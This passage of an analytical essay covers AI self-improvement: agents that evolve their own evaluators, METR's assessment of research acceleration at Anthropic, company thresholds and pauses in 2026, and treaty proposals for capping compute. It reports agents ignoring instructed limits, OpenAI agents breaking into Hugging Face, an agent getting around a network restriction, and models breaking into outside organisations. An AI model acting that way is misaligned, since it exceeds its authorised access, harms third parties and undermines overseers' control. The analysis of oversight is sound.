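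In one benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. A later system closed the gap by testing the instructions and having a model revise them.

Few systems are allowed to change their own evaluator. One exception is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its agents and their evaluators together because a fixed test may stop being useful as the agents improve. Nearly all the papers in the survey instead describe improvement measured by an automatic standard, with people checking the results.

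The survey describes this pattern as qualitative, not as a measured law. It searched for particular topics and capped the results for each search, which favoured recent and popular work. Papers from 2026 make up 74% of the collection. Simple keyword rules did much of the sorting, one person made the corrections, and about 54 of the 379 papers added in a second search were only loosely relevant. The pattern may also partly reflect what is easy to measure. Progress is easy to demonstrate with a proof checker, but an improvement in research judgment could go unnoticed because nobody has a good test for it.

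### Whether the fixed parts held

The reports on the benchmark runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, and on the four rounds of A-Evolve-Training, describe no case in which an agent altered a part that its designers had fixed. The agents could not change those parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in an isolated environment with strict time limits, and the meta agent in A-Evolve-Training could read its rules but not edit them.

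Limits that existed only as instructions were much less effective. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long a paper could be and how much time to spend exploring. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration and later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The agents seem to have lost track of their instructions over several days of work, and there is no sign that they were resisting control. This is a more mundane kind of failure than the ones Omohundro described. The deadline did hold until the researchers extended it by 24 hours, after the agents had described what they would do with more time.

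The fixed parts also limited the outcome, at least in part. Switching the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent to a newer language model immediately raised its score by 9.5 points, so the old model had limited its performance. But such a limit lasts only until somebody replaces the fixed part, and researchers have an incentive to do that because it can improve performance. The step that decides what to improve was fixed in 2025 but could be rewritten in 2026, and *Hyperagents* already reports early experiments with letting the system change how it chooses parents.

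These experiments don't show that the same barriers would hold against a more capable system. The agents were trying to score well on programming tasks and had no evident reason to attack the barriers, so the experiments hardly tested them.

Small experiments also give little evidence of where a larger one would level off. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 rounds, as planned, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Some results may not carry over to larger models, because experiments on those take so much more computation. Suppose repeated runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a researcher wants to confirm a gain of 0.01. Eight runs of each version would make the gain twice its standard error. If each run takes five minutes, as in some experiments on very small models, all 16 take 80 minutes when done one after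 another. If each takes a week, they take 16 weeks, or one week with 16 times as many chips. A larger system would therefore have to accept changes on weaker evidence or improve more slowly, unless it got better at predicting results from small runs.

Outsiders cannot easily run the larger experiments. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, as a researcher because the company had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research. That limit may slow other people's attempts at self-improvement, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how far the company's own systems have come. The survey has the same gap because the most advanced work takes place inside AI companies, and the survey can include only what they publish.

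## What AI companies have measured, and what happened when they stopped

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let a small team from METR study research that it normally keeps private. Naam had used METR's survey of technical workers to argue that the self-improvement loop was still weak. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might slow progress. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, most of the team judged that the models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

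### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, counts of code changes, the cost of running its AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

For the main estimate, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a passage describing the same speedup, according to which Anthropic's models seem to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

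That interval covers only the statistical noise in the index. METR's staff also had doubts about the index itself, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which METR lists among the ways it may have overestimated the speed-up. If Anthropic was later catching up after that slow period, its progress would look faster even without a new source of speed.

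The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, gives the same warning about an earlier speed-up it found around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. One reason to take the warning seriously is that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering well but chose their research directions badly.

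Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. When Naam wrote in September that he saw no break in the trend, he could not have known their scores. Anyone who judges the pace of research by released models will be some months behind, and this delay matters more as research speeds up.

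### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times its old level, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace would have reached about 1.2 times the old level without AI. AI's share was smaller at first, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic credited human researchers with the identifiable advances behind its Mythos model after interviewing the people who had made them.

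Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

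The gap between 12 and 2 is less strange than it looks. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting results. If AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, the week's work takes

0.5 / 12 + 0.5 ≈ 0.54 weeks

and the researcher is 1.85 times as fast overall. Even free and instant code could not raise this above 2. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, builds a similar bottleneck into a model of what Anthropic's larger output of code implies. The people polled may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they hand to the model. They may also be doing things that would not have been worth the effort before. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and about the value of what they produced for this sort of reason: someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has rarely learned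 ten times as much.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's opinions. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the staff survey cited in the company's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. The review also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. The November findings describe such a speed-up. Employees told METR that it comes mainly from AI assisting people and that AI makes few contributions entirely alone, though METR saw signs that these contributions would soon matter more.

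### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Some of the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging how long the acceleration can last.

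Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explains the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help rivals move faster and so increase the risk METR is worried about. He also calls the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be true, but commercial sensitivity alone would lead a company to redact a great deal.

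The public therefore has to trust METR more than METR thinks ideal. There are some grounds for trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also disclosed that its team disagreed, and that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. Anthropic had conflicting interests because it was preparing what might be the largest stock-market flotation ever. Investors like rapid progress, but they may not like a company that regulators consider dangerous.

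METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it says it is not confident in this assessment. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more details came in.

### More progress or more spending

A company can also improve its models faster by spending more. Before METR's report, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered a one-off jump in training computation as a rival explanation for the recent gains. METR is confident that training computation did not grow faster than before, which would rule out this explanation for Anthropic.

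But besides training, AI companies need chips to run experiments and the AI systems that help their researchers. The money available for all this has grown faster and faster. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of about 8-fold. That is 1.7, 2.2 and 3 doublings per year. Revenue growth therefore sped up by a factor of almost 1.8 in two years, close to the speed-up that METR found in the models.

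The objection is that the loop may be getting weaker while progress gets faster. Suppose software efficiency and research inputs both used to triple every year, so that r, the returns to research effort, was 1. Now efficiency grows ninefold a year, twice the old pace, but research inputs grow 27-fold. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, r is now two thirds, and progress would slow once spending stopped accelerating.

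This does not contradict METR's 80%. An AI agent that runs experiments all night also uses computing power, so the same gain can be attributed to either AI or computing power. The difference matters for imposed limits because restricting chips can slow gains that depend on running ever more agents on ever more chips, but does much less if the agents mostly find ways to do more with the same chips. METR had seen Anthropic's spending on agents and would be well placed to say which is closer to the truth, but its evidence on such questions is largely redacted.

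### Two companies' measures of automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a measure of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that, by its index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so a change in how those models rate could be mistaken for a change in who leads.

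The index also measures how common AI-led work is, which is different from how much it speeds things up. If Claude did its 26% in no time at all and everything else went on as before, research would be only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. A doubling therefore has to come largely from help with the other 74%, which agrees with what METR heard in its interviews.

Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this projection as one of several that agree. But the two published values fit more than one curve. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If the odds multiply as they did between February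 and August, from about 0.01 to about 0.35, the share reaches 92% on the same date. The last tasks may be the hardest to hand over, in which case both figures would be too high.

OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a percentage in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in November The Indian Express still described the company as reporting strong progress towards it.

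The two claims cannot be ranked. A system might lead a quarter of all research by doing thousands of small jobs, none of which would take a person a whole day. Another might complete week-long projects but lead very little of the research, because few projects are defined clearly enough to hand over. To compare the two companies' systems, an outsider would want to see their results on the same tasks, with a record of each human correction.

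Both companies say that people do the highest-level work. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. OpenAI sees human direction and correction as the remaining constraint, while Anthropic stresses whether its safety work can keep up.

### What researchers expected

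METR's finding surprised close followers of the subject, including, according to Mowshowitz, the METR team itself. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for studying how AI might automate AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Engineering is only part of research, so this implied a smaller overall gain.

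Older forecasts look slower still. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested in its abstract that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on hard, months-long projects "in under a decade". By September 2026, a paper by more than 20 researchers, reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, mentioned tentative extrapolations in which AI automates such projects by mid-2028. In May, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder.

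Larger panels are more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and among those who expected general AI this century, the median forecast was 2050. The survey defined general AI as a system better than nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. A system could automate much of AI research long before it met that standard, so the forecast is little direct evidence about self-improvement. The institute has also found that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks.

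None of these is a good sample of the people who do the research. METR spoke to about 15 staff at one company. Those staff know things the panels do not, but they chose to work there and have a stake in the outcome, and many own shares. Forecasters have repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was, which is a reason to give fast forecasts more weight than the panels do. How much more is unclear, because a forecaster who underestimated the speed of progress on benchmarks may still be right about progress in research judgment.

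### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down a level of AI self-improvement that should change how they behave. Anthropic's policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of progress by AI, and the dividing line appears to be a factor of about two. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

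METR read both versions. Using figures from the private one, it calculated that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, thought they had probably also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

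As of early November, Anthropic had not found that any current model had crossed the self-improvement threshold, although it was still evaluating the data. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, described in UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company warned that it may soon reach the threshold and that faster research could outpace its ability to develop and test safety measures. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

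Companies list many dangers in such filings because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, so a warning there doesn't necessarily mean the company expects that danger. The admission about late recognition is more informative. A threshold at a factor of two is hard to use when the best available measurement could mean anything from 1.3 to 3. If the company waits until it is sure of a crossing, it will act late, but METR's review implies that acting as soon as a crossing is plausible would have meant acting in July.

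The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That rating requires stronger security, such as better protection against model theft, but research continues. A model counts as "Critical" if it can do AI research fully automatically, or if for several months it produces each generation's improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

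The only level that triggers a stop is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for months. Three months spent confirming that measurement would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these levels may change.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, each time because of an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. On August 7, it paused internal work on its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models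 for release. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later.

The second pause was wider. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press also linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

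This September pause comes closest to halting self-improvement. An AI system needs tools to run code, start an experiment or read the result, so it cannot do research without them. By stopping tool use, OpenAI suspended its best models' research along with the training of their successors. Older or weaker models could presumably still help its staff, which would preserve some of the speed-up.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. On July 30, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Other training evidently continued, because METR's list of unreleased models includes one that finished training in August or September and another that finished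 in September or October. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for the company in October, after both the pause and the appeal.

A company moving at twice its old pace loses little progress by pausing for a few weeks. If it stops completely for four weeks of the year, it still makes 1.85 years' worth of progress at the old rate. A partial pause slows progress less, since researchers can use the time to plan experiments, write code or prepare data for the next run.

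The companies made these decisions themselves and also decided when they had done enough to continue. Among outsiders, Hugging Face disclosed the first attack before OpenAI had traced it, and METR and another research group later investigated what the agents had done. But nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered it to keep the largest run on hold after August 28.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in the version that took effect on February 24. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a careful company that pauses alone only lets a less careful one take the lead.

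The summer pause does not conflict with the new policy, because stopping work on some training environments for a few weeks gives up little of a company's lead. A long halt could conflict with it. A company two months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be in front, but after four months it would be two months behind. Amodei's September appeal asked for coordination. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive did not. Companies that want a longer pause than their lead allows have reason to ask governments for one that binds everybody.

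The pauses show that companies can halt their own training runs for weeks after a public embarrassment, with modest losses. People carried out these pauses. In September, OpenAI's staff could see which run had gone wrong and end it, and they knew what the other runs were for. In July, they had taken a week to learn that their own agents were responsible. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it may change its policy to keep people in control. If AI nevertheless does a larger share of the research, the staff who have to call the next pause will know less about what they are stopping.

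## Rationing computing power: proposals and their weak points

A rule that binds every AI company must apply to something outsiders can count. Chips and power stations are the most discussed targets for limiting self-improvement from outside because they are physical objects with owners and locations. Intelligence can't be counted, and a new training method is hard to track because it can be sent in an email.

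### Why chips are the obvious place

Advanced chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that controls any of these steps can slow the supply to everyone further down the chain.

The largest data centres are also hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which is close to the output of a large power station. Satellites can photograph a site like that, and its power suppliers know how much electricity it uses.

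### Laws that count computation without capping it

Existing laws use computing power as a threshold, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the authorities, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Neither law sets an upper limit, so a company that meets these duties may train a model with as much computing power as it can afford.

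In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further than those laws and called on the companies to work together. They described coordinated efforts to pace AI development as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

### From a red line to a draft treaty

Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on several lines that AI should not cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself without people's help and "explicit human approval". The rule covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact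 copies, so it would apply to a model that trains its own successor.

The line restricts who decides, not how much computing power anyone uses. Its weak point is the word "approval". AI companies already use models to write code and prepare training data for the next model. A manager who approves every proposal within ten seconds would satisfy the wording.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed limiting computation itself. It borrowed some principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, later worked out a much more detailed version. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China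 with these rules:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Needs neither |

People could keep using existing models, but the ban would stop companies from training many of them again. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

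The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and achieves half of that in practice, 16 chips need two weeks for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about four years for one of 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore quite easily reach the level that needs approval, but not the banned level.

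The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods worked, among other conditions. They also think the halt must apply everywhere. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project. They accept that the political will does not yet exist.

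### Slowing down instead of stopping

The proposals of 2026 came from inside the AI companies and ask for much less. In July, more than 1,200 employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", most of which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

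The signatories give two reasons why nobody is slowing down already. The first is that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. The second is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

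Governments have some tools. Fortune also reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. But the suspension restricted finished models from one company, while the letter calls for a way to slow the research behind such models in several countries at once.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei does not want to halt training. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the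 dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

Amodei wants to ration mainly China's supply of chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country. US companies would keep their chips and accept limits on how they use them.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) made this more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five principles. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement: after training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) adds that there would be narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests, and that the fifth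 principle would let the authorities stop the training or use of highly capable models that fail to meet safety standards. Nobody outside OpenAI had that power during the company's pauses.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

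A waiting period between generations of models does little to slow development at the present pace, but would do much more in a runaway. If a generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait makes it 16% longer. If it takes a week, the same wait makes it three times as long, and a 75-day wait makes it almost 12 times as long. A waiting period also keeps the time between generations from shrinking to zero. Toby Ord considers that shrinking necessary for growth to approach infinity at a definite date.

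These figures assume that research stops during the wait, but the previous model can continue it, so the delay would be shorter. A company might also improve a model through many small updates, and the rule would have to define which updates count as a new model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes that, once the process takes off, six more generations would bring AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, they would total 12 to 18 months, which could make a real difference if people used the time well.

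Others want to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently. Amodei's reply to such demands is that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

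### A fixed cap loosens every year

A waiting period depends on the calendar, but a cap on FLOP depends on what a FLOP can achieve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will do the work of 9 × 10^24 after two years, although the law has not changed. Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, and so do their consequences:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
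|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher and colleagues take the figure of 3 from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied how much less computation a language model needs to predict text equally well. Estimates of about 6 are based on benchmark scores, which also reflect better post-training and other gains that text prediction doesn't capture.

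The range of 16 to 60 measures how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls after somebody has reached it. Catching up is easier than being first, because followers know that the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of stronger models.

For a treaty, the lower figures matter most for estimating how soon someone could surpass today's best models, and the higher ones for estimating how soon someone with a small cluster could rebuild them. If nobody trained stronger models, followers would eventually have nothing left to copy, and catching up would probably slow down too. But they could still learn from today's models when the treaty began.

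Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and his colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors who lowered the cap by a factor of three each year would not be ready for another invention like that. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

Lowering the cap each year to keep pace with a threefold yearly gain would also require shrinking the largest cluster that people may keep without monitoring, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

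They therefore want to restrict research as well, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Monitored training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods. Governments would look for forbidden research through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and could focus on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

That small number made the plan more realistic in 2025 than it is now. If AI systems can do much of the research, governments also have to check what those systems are working on, and they can't rely on a model to act as a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could substantially automate AI development, because such a system could find more efficient algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads a quarter of its research suggests that AI is close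 to that point or already past it.

### Would a cap also slow the search for better algorithms?

Someone who favours a cap can reply that finding better algorithms takes computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and some ideas show their benefit only at a large scale. The yearly gain of 3 also comes from a period when the supply of chips grew quickly, so it might be much smaller under a cap.

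If a cap halved the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would triple every two years instead of every year. It would then take 8.4 years, rather than 4.2, before a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what now takes 10^26. Those four extra years would be valuable, but the cap would still become less restrictive over time.

The strength of this reply depends on whether research labour can replace computing power, and Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from their data. It also depends on whether the cap applies to each run or to the total number of chips. A company with 100,000 chips, each achieving 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP every 200 seconds, or more than 400 a day. None of these runs would need approval under the treaty's thresholds. If small experiments predict what works in large models, a cap on run size would hardly slow such a company, and only the separate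 restrictions on research would stop it. A cap on total chips would slow it more.

The reply seems partly right. A cap on total computing power would probably slow the search for better algorithms but not stop it. This is a reason to expect a cap to last somewhat longer than the table suggests, but it doesn't justify relying on one for decades.

### From training to use

Toby Ord has pointed out that computation is moving from training to use. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. A model's ability then depends partly on how much computing power its user devotes to running it, which a threshold for training doesn't cover.

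The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP but sets no similar limit on running a trained model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so it can produce about 5 × 10^12 tokens with 10^24 FLOP. If an AI researcher uses ten million tokens a day, that is enough for almost 1,400 years of work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their plan focuses on training because they want to stop before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run. After that point, governments would also have to control use, which would require more invasive measures. A company with a capable model could also have it solve hard problems and then train it on its own best solutions. Each round of training might be small, and most of the computation would go into solving the problems, which would look like ordinary use.

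This weakens limits on training runs more than limits on chips. A thousand AI researchers need chips every day they work, so whoever controls the supply can still limit their number. But running AIs is easier to divide among sites than training them. The researchers could work in many small data centres that need little communication with each other, and these are harder to find than Colossus 2.

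### What an inspector can see

Outside observers can tell that a data centre is running and roughly how much power it draws, but they can't easily tell what it is computing. Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, but the two overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model first produces many answers to practice problems, in the same way it answers customers, and is then trained on the best ones.

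Proponents of rationing hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips, which could report what each chip is doing. These do not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Remote methods are also at an early stage, and chip owners could avoid some of them by refusing software updates.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. A cluster of 16 chips draws around 20 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 16 American homes, and would not stand out in a satellite photograph. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, intelligence work and surprise inspections to find them.

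Finding nearly all the chips might not be enough, because the danger depends on how many remain hidden. Suppose the world has ten million advanced chips and inspectors locate 99% of them. If one group secretly assembled the other 100,000, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and one of 10^26 in about 23 days. A site that large would be hard to conceal, but because such a small share of the chips would be enough, the treaty would have to track old chips as well as new ones. Other countries would also have little time to respond if a government openly broke the agreement. Destroying the chips and the factories would extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so that people could keep using existing AI.

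A waiting period is also hard to verify, because an inspector has to know which model did which work and for what purpose. Amodei relies on evaluators inside the company for this, much as some countries place supervisors inside banks. Mowshowitz praises the idea but writes that companies have not given these evaluators everything that "employee-like access" suggests, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write one set of documents to satisfy the law and follow another. METR's weeks at Anthropic partly support these concerns, since it learned a great deal but could publish little of its evidence.

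Even an honest company might not know how close it is to a limit on self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the field's most neglected topic. FLOP are easier to count, which may explain why so many rules use them even though they measure the danger poorly.

### Limiting what an AI can do and know

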